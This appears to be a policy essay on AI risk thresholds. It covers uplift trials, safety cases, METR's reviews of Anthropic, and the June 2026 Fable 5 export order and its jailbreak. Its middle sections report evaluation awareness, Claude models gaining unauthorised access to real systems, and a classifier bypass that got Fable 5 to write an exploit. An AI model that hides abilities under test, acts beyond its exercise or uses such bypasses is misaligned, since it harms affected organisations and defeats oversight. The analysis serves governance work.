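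A numerical threshold is attractive mainly because it commits people to a limit before they know the result. Without one, a company that has spent a year on a model can decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Even with a threshold, the company can still adjust its risk estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds create an incentive to produce low estimates. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to inform release decisions but not to determine them, and that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which risk thresholds can help to set.

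### Why aviation can use such small numbers

Under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers could not verify this by flight testing. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, so a manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft.

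Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often a fatal combination of failures would occur. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Maintenance records and accident investigations from the whole fleet then show whether the assumptions were right.

AI developers can't build up an estimate in this way. The safeguards around a model don't fail independently, because two classifiers trained on similar examples may miss the same request, and a jailbreak that works on one copy of a model works on every identical copy. Attackers also deliberately search for the combination that fails, unlike a physical process such as metal fatigue. Developers replace their models within months, so the record from one model may not apply to the next. The worst harms have few or no precedents.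 A developer that claims a risk of "one in a billion" therefore lacks measurements comparable to those behind an aircraft manufacturer's claim.

Developers have four partial sources of evidence: trials with people, models of how harm would occur, structured arguments, and records of what has already gone wrong.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model changes what people can do, which is one link in the chain. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large trial on an unreleased model for Amazon. The 527 participants wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, they played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear scenario involved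 a smuggler with $75,000. Most participants had taken at least one relevant college course, but none had a degree in the subject.

The researchers divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups of roughly 45:

- **Group A** planned with ordinary internet search on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second.
- **Group B** planned with internet search only.
- **Group C** planned with the model from the start.

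The researchers measured "generative uplift", how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch, by comparing Group C's plans with the first-day plans of the other two groups. They measured "revisionist uplift", how much it helps people improve an existing plan, by comparing Group A's plans from its two days. Technical and operational experts scored each plan without knowing whether the model had helped.

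Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if at least one score rose, in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale's range. Because they compared many scores, they made the significance test stricter to avoid false alarms. Separate criteria covered the quality of the instructions and the experts' estimates of how likely a model-assisted plan was to succeed.

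| Weapon type | Rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | Not assessed | No |

The model met the study's criterion for expert-level instruction (10% of ratings) for all four types of weapon but produced material uplift for only one. For the other three, it would have failed a rule against expert-level instructions but passed a rule against material uplift. Its instructions for chemical weapons, for example, often reached expert level, but the experts found no technical improvement over plans that people had made with a search engine.

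After the radiological result, Amazon added training against the problem and updated its content filters. On a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is how an outcome requirement is supposed to work, because the developer could choose its remedy and only had to achieve the required result.

I would be more cautious about the three negative results. Under the decision rule, a finding of uplift requires strong evidence, so a noisy or small study tends to end in "no material uplift". Requiring both comparisons to agree makes a negative finding even more likely. A model could greatly help people start a plan but not help those who already had one, and the result would still be "no material uplift". The rule is a defensible way to decide which hazards need more work, but a regulator who wants assurance of safety needs strong evidence that there is no material uplift.

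An earlier RAND Corporation experiment, described by Gupta and colleagues, has the same weakness to a greater degree. Fifteen teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, and RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. With so few teams, the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference unless it was very large.

Nobody carries out the plans in this type of trial, so the chances in the table are expert judgements of written plans, not measurements of attacks. The participants were also volunteers who worked for a day or two, while a real attacker might spend months and learn to use the model well.

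### How many people a trial needs

To show that uplift is small, a trial has to rule out a large value. Suppose that 10% of people complete a task without the model, and the requirement says that the model must not raise this by five percentage points or more. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / d²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with the model, and d is the rise to rule out. The value z₁ is 1.645 if the regulator accepts a 5% chance of passing a model whose true effect is right at the limit. The value z₂ is 0.842 if the developer wants an 80% chance of passing when the model has no effect at all. With both success rates at 10%,

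n = (2.487)² × (0.09 + 0.09) / (0.05)² ≈ 445

So the trial needs about 890 people, 445 with the model and 445 without it. If 45 of those without the model succeed, the model passes only if no more than 51 of those with it do. With 55 successes, the difference would be just over two percentage points, well under the five-point limit, but a true rise of more than five points could still produce that result by chance.

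Stricter limits quickly become impractical:

| Rise to rule out | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | about 110 |
| 5 percentage points | about 445 |
| 2 percentage points | about 2,800 |
| 1 percentage point | about 11,100 |

These figures assume that the model has no effect. If it truly raises success by two points, which the five-point rule allows, each group needs about 1,340 people for the same chance of passing. And with 45 people per group, a pass-or-fail trial could rule out only a rise of about 16 points. (Gupta and colleagues used graded scores, which carry more information per person, so the comparison is a little unfair to them.)

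Recruitment adds to the difficulty. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants, and at that rate a trial with 890 participants would need almost 12,000 invitations. That trial would test only one task on one version of a model. A regulator could reduce the work by using graded scores, by testing the strongest of several similar models, or by accepting a higher limit. It shouldn't accept a small trial's failure to find a difference as showing that the requirement is met.

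### From a trial to a yearly risk

Even a perfect trial measures only the success rate of people who try, while the requirement limits the chance of an attack. A risk model connects the two. Koessler and colleagues define it as a mapping of the pathways from risk factors to harm, and its simplest form is a multiplication.

Take some invented numbers. Each year 20 people seriously try to make a biological weapon. One in 100 succeeds without AI, and one in 100 of those who succeed manages to use the weapon before anyone stops them. The yearly chance of an attack is then about 20 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.002, or 20 in 10,000. Suppose that a model would raise the success rate of anyone it helped from 1% to 1.5%:

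| Situation | Yearly chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| No model | 20 in 10,000 |
| Model with no safeguards | 30 in 10,000 |
| Model whose filters stop nine in ten attackers from getting help | 21 in 10,000 |
| The same model, after better DNA screening halves everyone's success | 10.5 in 10,000 |

If the model may add no more than two in 10,000, the filters are enough, because they reduce the addition from ten in 10,000 to one in 10,000. The model's ability is the same in every row that includes the model.

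If the developer paid for the better DNA screening in the last row, it could argue that its release cut the risk from 20 to 10.5 and that it should be free to remove the filters. A regulator could reply that the screening would save more lives without the model. The drafter therefore has to specify in the rule whether the "without the model" case includes defences the developer funded.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the number of attackers. If there are two, the filtered model adds 0.1 in 10,000. If there are 200, it adds ten in 10,000, which is five times the limit. A trial with thousands of participants wouldn't narrow this range. More people might also attempt an attack if a model could help them, and a fixed number of attackers doesn't account for that.

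Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticizes precise-looking estimates of catastrophe and calls for scrutiny of the pathways, assumptions and mathematics behind them. Its two authors say they have no expertise in AI, but they have spent years on similar arguments about climate and nuclear power, and their advice applies directly to outcome requirements. A developer should have to publish each factor in its risk model, with a range and supporting evidence. The regulator can then see which factor determines the result and require the system to pass at the cautious end of that factor's range.

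### Safety cases

Developers can't test for some harms, such as misalignment, by giving volunteers a task to attempt. A misaligned model acts on aims or tendencies that its developer didn't intend. For these harms, a developer can offer a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each.

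Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its argument about misalignment in this way. It considers whether misaligned models could cause a catastrophe, mostly through the company's own use of them, and rests its conclusion on eight claims. They fall into groups:

- **Ability:** The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly (claim 1).
- **Tendency:** Known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and severe misalignment limited to certain contexts has low expected harm (claims 2 to 4).
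- **Safeguards:** Monitoring, restrictions and other measures would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned (claims 5 and 6).
- **Completeness:** The report has considered the right threats, and the risk that someone deliberately built in misalignment is low (claims 7 and 8).

This layout lets a critic dispute a particular claim instead of arguing about whether Anthropic is trustworthy. It also shows which claims matter most. For example, if the models can't do serious harm covertly, doubts about their tendencies are less urgent.

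Several layers of argument look stronger than they are when they depend on the same assumption. Suppose each of three layers has a one in ten chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000 if the errors are independent, but one in ten if a single mistake would defeat all three.

Evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested, could be such a mistake. The model may then hide an ability or act more obediently. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations. In March, METR (2026) had raised the same concern about an earlier Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about how sensitive the company's alignment tests were.

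The direction of the error is also hard to predict. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what most people would expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. The tests therefore helped rank the models but misstated how often each would misbehave, and a risk threshold depends on that rate.

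The wording of a safety case can also make it hard to compare with a threshold. Anthropic's claims use terms such as "low", "unlikely" and "somewhat likely". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, notes that the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" since the previous report. Such ratings are useful for comparison over time, but if a law set a limit of one in 100,000 a year, an assessor couldn't tell from the word "low" whether the company had met it.

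### Incident records

Records of failures can correct a safety case, much as accident reports do in aviation. They can show that a risk estimate was too low more easily than they can confirm that it was right. Ten years without a catastrophe are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost one every three years. For rare disasters, the useful records are those of smaller failures and near misses.

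These records depend heavily on the search, as Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only when gathering material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no others as serious.

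An assessor who read the first announcement would have counted three incidents. The later search was thousands of times larger, so its result deserves more confidence, though it relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models.

Outside testers may also see more than the developer does. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 attempts, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had switched off the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's general-release models, as is normal in such tests, so this rate does not apply to ordinary customers. The result is still evidence about the model's tendencies, which matters for a safety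 case that relies on those tendencies being mild.

Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing an incident. The blogger's account of the Risk Report mentions a gap in Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers that went undetected for eleven months. Anthropic downgraded its earlier assessment of that risk after disclosing the gap. During those months, a clean incident record would have made the classifiers appear to work. An outcome requirement should therefore make developers report safeguard failures as well as harm.

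Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company has seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Counts of such attempts, pooled across companies, would also help estimate how many people try, which is the most uncertain factor in risk models. They would still miss anyone who used an open-weight model on a private computer.

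### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

In October 2026 METR published an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined the claim in Anthropic's August report that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

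They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

How long the agreement holds depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, they meet the outcome requirement only because their capability is limited, and the finding no longer applies once a more capable model arrives. A finding based on strong safeguards might still apply to the next model. A regulator that relies on a finding based on limited capability should therefore require a new assessment whenever capability rises noticeably.

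Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but removed nothing. The reviewers could say whether the argument was convincing, but they could not run their own tests to check the evidence behind it.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and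 disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them.

In its accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this hazard. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. Both reviews supported Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low more than they supported its argument for that conclusion.

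### When the developer supplies the evidence

Anthropic deserves some credit for writing down its reasoning and letting outsiders read it, since METR could not have criticised it otherwise. But Anthropic also decided which tests to run, how widely to search for incidents, and what the public could see. Mother Jones notes that access for groups like METR depends on company policy, and that this arrangement is far from the independence required of bank examiners.

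Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers are better off not testing whether criminals can combine their own models' harmless answers into an effective attack. A developer that finds its model giving dangerous answers can fix them, but one that finds such an attack may have no fix and will have to admit that it is knowingly selling a tool for attackers. They would have outsiders lead these tests, though they add that outsiders have funders and interests of their own.

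An outcome requirement should therefore give an independent assessor the right to choose tests, search the raw transcripts and see the evidence for every claim in the safety case. Where trade secrets prevent publication, a regulator's own staff should be able to read the unpublished material. The developer can still write the first draft of the safety case, since it knows the system best.

The rule also has to state how sure the assessor must be. Consider two versions:

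> The assessor's best estimate of the risk must be below the limit.

> The assessor must be confident, on evidence it has checked, that the risk is below the limit.

If the limit were "low", Anthropic's August report would have passed the first version and failed the second, based on METR's October findings. If a drafter writes only that the risk "must be low", the company and the regulator will have to argue over which version was meant, probably just before a release.

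## A worked case: the June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after releasing them. The government didn't name a safety requirement in the order that the models had failed. The government, Anthropic and outside experts then argued over whether the models were safe enough, and their answers depended on which requirement each had in mind.

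### One model in two forms

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend networks or run infrastructure. The two share an underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead and the user was told. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5 and offered it only through Project Glasswing, its programme for vetted defenders.

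Some coverage described this as if Anthropic had removed the capability. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called Fable 5 a version meant to "leave out" the ability to find and exploit software flaws. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* more accurately reported that Fable keeps Mythos's abilities behind layers of safeguards. The first layer checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse, and the second is a classifier. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they would get the same verdict under a capability requirement.

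In Anthropic's launch tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks because the classifiers blocked flagged requests outright. Nobody in those tests tried to get past the classifiers. For an ordinary customer, Opus 4.8 would have answered the flagged requests instead, so the customer would have had roughly Opus 4.8's cyber ability. In the Firefox test described earlier, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off produced about ten times as many working exploits as Opus 4.8.

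A later test shows more directly how safeguards affect a single model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Claude Opus 5.5's results on CyScenarioBench, the test of multistage attacks, under the safeguards for different groups of users. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges.

| Access level | Attempts blocked at some point | Attempts completed |
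|---|---|---|
| General public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access, for investigating incidents and analysing malware | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access, which adds authorised simulated attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The results for the general public are weak evidence of how well the safeguards work against a user who is trying to get around them. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had invited outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, and Anthropic warned at launch that it probably couldn't prevent them all.

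### The order of June 12

The order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

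Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't explain how those users might use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule he cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but he restricted access for foreign nationals in general. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one (S&P Global, 2026).

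Anthropic learned of the more specific worry in conversation. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company said its understanding was that the government had heard of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The government had given it only verbal evidence, but the company had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

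The two sides also disagreed about what had happened before the release. Officials complained that Anthropic had gone ahead with it before the government could set up the clearinghouse planned under a new executive order on AI and cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. But a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Relations were already bad, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. This history makes it harder to infer a safety standard from the order, since officials may also have been reacting to the company's conduct.

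### What the bypass did

The report came from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In its first statement, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which is a routine request from a programmer.

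That statement mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The code demonstrating an exploit appears in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30. This matters because the company's classifiers were supposed to block exploit writing but not all searches for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5 had done nothing unusual. Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it listed for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anyone can download Kimi, so restricting Fable couldn't have kept this particular help from a foreign intelligence service.

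This is good evidence about the outputs in the Amazon report, but it doesn't show how much more the technique could have unlocked. To find out, a tester would use the technique on Fable 5 with harder targets, on which Mythos 5 succeeds and weaker models fail. If Fable 5 still failed, the bypass would be narrow. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its post gives detailed comparisons only for the reported vulnerabilities.

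Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic expects that answers in the remaining cases will lack the detail an attacker would need. The new classifier also produces more false positives in routine coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

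A blocked request now goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and reproduce the exploit demonstration. Someone who tries the Amazon technique may therefore still get much the same help from a different Claude model. The new classifier stopped a bypass of Fable 5, but if Anthropic's comparison is right, it barely changed what an attacker could do.

### How the government lifted the order

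The government restored Mythos 5 first. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to its own foreign employees, or to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he explained that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and to tighten the licence rules again.

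On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Anthropic published four commitments alongside the news:

- to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards for testing;
- to share information quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
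- to work towards a common voluntary standard for the industry.

Some of Anthropic's commitments continued earlier cooperation, and the company didn't present any of them as conditions for lifting the order. Axios reported after the June 26 letter that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Another developer therefore can't tell from the letter what its own model would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

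### The case for acting and the case against

The government had good reasons to worry before it knew how serious the bypass was. Anthropic itself described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 gave the public access to the same weights behind filters, and outsiders got past one of those filters within days. Officials couldn't tell from one example how widely the technique would work, and a foreign intelligence service that found a more powerful technique would have no reason to report it. The government could also lift a suspension within weeks, but it couldn't undo the theft of military secrets.

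Anthropic answered that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, and that recalling a model for one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same rule to everyone. The company had instead tried to make wide-ranging jailbreaks hard to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect and stop attacks. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

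More than 80 security executives and experts, and later more than 100, supported the company in an open letter. They argued that the models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good, and that the controls deprived defenders of the best tools. These arguments are in tension. If several other models can do the same work, defenders lose less without Fable. If Fable is much better than the alternatives, defenders lose more, but so do attackers who might have bypassed its safeguards. The experts' case is strongest for the routine vulnerability finding in the Amazon report, where other models were good enough, so the order prevented little harm.

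Later testing supported Anthropic's claim that its safeguards were unusually strong. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July test in which FAR.AI tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. FAR.AI found 448 universal attacks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after more than $14,200 of searching.

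The 1,000 random attacks give a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on how often an attack of that type would be universal against Fable 5. They don't rule out a different type of attack, because FAR.AI combined techniques that were already public. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a jailbreak that was later used to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model with a perfect result.

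### Three possible standards

The published record is consistent with at least three standards for Fable 5, and each leads to a different verdict. The table shows the verdicts for the models before and after the classifier change.

| Standard | Fable 5 on June 12 | Fable 5 with the new classifier | Mythos 5 for vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can bypass a safeguard | Fails | Fails | Hardly applies, because Anthropic had lifted the cyber safeguards |
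| Users can't reach a dangerous cyber capability | Depends on what counts as dangerous | Depends on what counts as dangerous | Fails by design |
| The release adds no significant harm | Probably passes on the published evidence | Probably passes, with little change | Depends on vetting and security |

The Decoder thought the government was demanding something close to the first standard, an "unhackable" model. No known frontier model would meet it. Even the new classifier would fall short, because it blocks over 99% of cases but not all of them, and a persistent user can keep trying. Under this standard, any successful bypass is a failure, whether it reveals a devastating new exploit or a bug that every scanner already finds.

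The second standard permits harmless bypasses, so someone has to define which capabilities are dangerous. If writing any exploit counts, Fable 5 failed on June 12 because it wrote one. If only the abilities that set Mythos apart from other models count, nobody had publicly shown a failure. The UK institute's partial progress was a reason for doubt, but it didn't show that someone could reach those abilities.

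Anthropic mostly argued for the third standard, under which the comparison with other models is the main evidence. An assessor would still need to know how far the technique reached and whether its intended users could already do as well without it. A military intelligence service has its own hackers and can run Kimi, so it would gain almost nothing from help with simple vulnerabilities. It could gain a great deal, though, from faster discovery of vulnerabilities that its experts would otherwise miss.

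The government's actions don't fit any one of these standards neatly. The government restored the less restricted model first, to organisations it had approved, so it evidently wasn't requiring that the capability be absent from the weights or unreachable by everyone. The phrase "diversion risks" suggests concern about an outcome, the wrong people using the model. Yet the main change to Fable 5 was a fix for one reported bypass, and such a fix would matter most under the first standard.

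A drafter who wanted to prevent that outcome could write something more precise:

> No user outside the approved group may, within stated limits of effort, obtain a working exploit that widely available tools could not have produced. If someone reports a bypass, the developer must test how far it reaches on secret targets chosen by an independent assessor.

This would have given Anthropic and the government a specific test to run on June 12. It might also have justified a brief suspension while they ran it, but the rule would need to set a deadline.

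### Four categories of cyber use

After the models returned, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. The list divides cyber work into four categories, based partly on whether an activity helps attackers or defenders more.

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, writing malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
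| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, simulated attacks, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known vulnerabilities, analysing logs | Allow, although some mistaken blocks occur |

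The classifier blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this precautionary blocking a safety margin. A small bypass may reach only the harmless requests in this margin. Anthropic put the Amazon technique in this category, so under its policy the technique did not reach the dangerous requests that the classifier mainly existed to block.

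Both dual-use categories include finding vulnerabilities, which is the weak point. The right category for a case depends on whether other models could find the same vulnerability, and nobody knows that when a user asks for code to be checked. A classifier can only guess from the request, and an assessor can sort the cases properly only afterwards, by running other models on the same code.

Anthropic has since adopted a more workable distinction, between source code, the form programmers write, and compiled programs, the form computers run. According to its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 allows anyone to search for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searches in compiled programs, because attackers more often have only that version. A classifier can usually detect which of the two a user has supplied. Less than three months after the order, most of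 the behaviour in the Amazon report was therefore permitted on a more capable model. It is less clear whether the exploit demonstration would be permitted, since Anthropic allows some inputs that demonstrate a vulnerability but not working exploits.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic also drafted a scale for deciding how serious a bypass is. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one before. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

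- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

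The assessor adds the scores to get a provisional level, which can go up but not down. The assessor may raise it, for example, if a narrow technique has revealed a critical vulnerability in widely used software or if the developer has no quick fix. But if the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, no matter how easy it is to find or use.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would be rated CJS-0, because other models produced the same results without a bypass. It might have scored highly for ease of use, but that would not change the rating. If a tester had shown that it also found vulnerabilities that other models could not, the capability gain would no longer be zero and the other axes would matter.

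Anthropic illustrates the moving comparison with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software. It became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a new and dangerous capability. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find the same vulnerability is rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects it and the capability gain is zero.

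A capability requirement that "the model must not find Log4Shell" would produce the same result on both dates. The scale is more useful for deciding which bypass to fix first, since blocking searches for Log4Shell now protects almost nobody. But its point of comparison moves, which is a problem for a regulator trying to limit total risk. If one company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's model can receive lower severity ratings. FAR.AI's $58 jailbreak of Grok makes this a practical concern. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with the tools an attacker already has, so a drafter should state whether those tools include rival models whose safeguards are easy to bypass.

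Adding the scores can also hide important differences. A technique that scores 2 for capability gain and 1 for discoverability has the same total as one with those scores reversed, if they are otherwise equal. But the first may be much more dangerous in the hands of an intelligence service that has the resources to search for it. Although nobody can lower the final level, whoever scores the capability gain can end the assessment by choosing zero. In the Fable case, unless someone else did the scoring, that choice would have belonged to the company trying to get its product back on sale.

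The draft doesn't specify the level at which a government should order a company to withdraw a model. Anthropic does commit to immediately starting work on a temporary fix for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It has also set up a programme for researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### What has become of the scale

Anthropic said in June that it was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI as well as Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls Anthropic's document "strikingly similar" to the Forum's framework, but found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the latter.

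The Forum's version also uses a moving comparison and four axes, each scored from zero to three. It gives more weight to capability gain, which limits how high or low the other scores can take the final rating. This should reduce the problem with simple addition. A capability gain of zero means the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, while three means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. These definitions can conflict, because a mediocre model with no safeguards may still offer nothing beyond existing tools. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

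Security specialists have long used a similar system for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) treats Anthropic's proposal as important and looks for lessons in two decades of experience with such scores. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the Amazon bypass was minor at most, but saw the proposal as a bid to write rules for the whole industry. That concern is reasonable, since the incident that shut down Anthropic's own product would score zero on its proposed scale. The Forum's version has more authors, but the Forum's members all sell models that the ratings could affect.

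AI Frontiers says that outside researchers need effective ways to report jailbreaks to developers. A developer can't score a technique it never hears about. The scale also gives a low discoverability score to a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, even though an intelligence service might have found it too and kept it secret.

Anthropic used the four categories and the four axes in its September system card. It reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. That statement covers only the top level, so a regulator can't tell from it whether anyone had found a jailbreak rated high.

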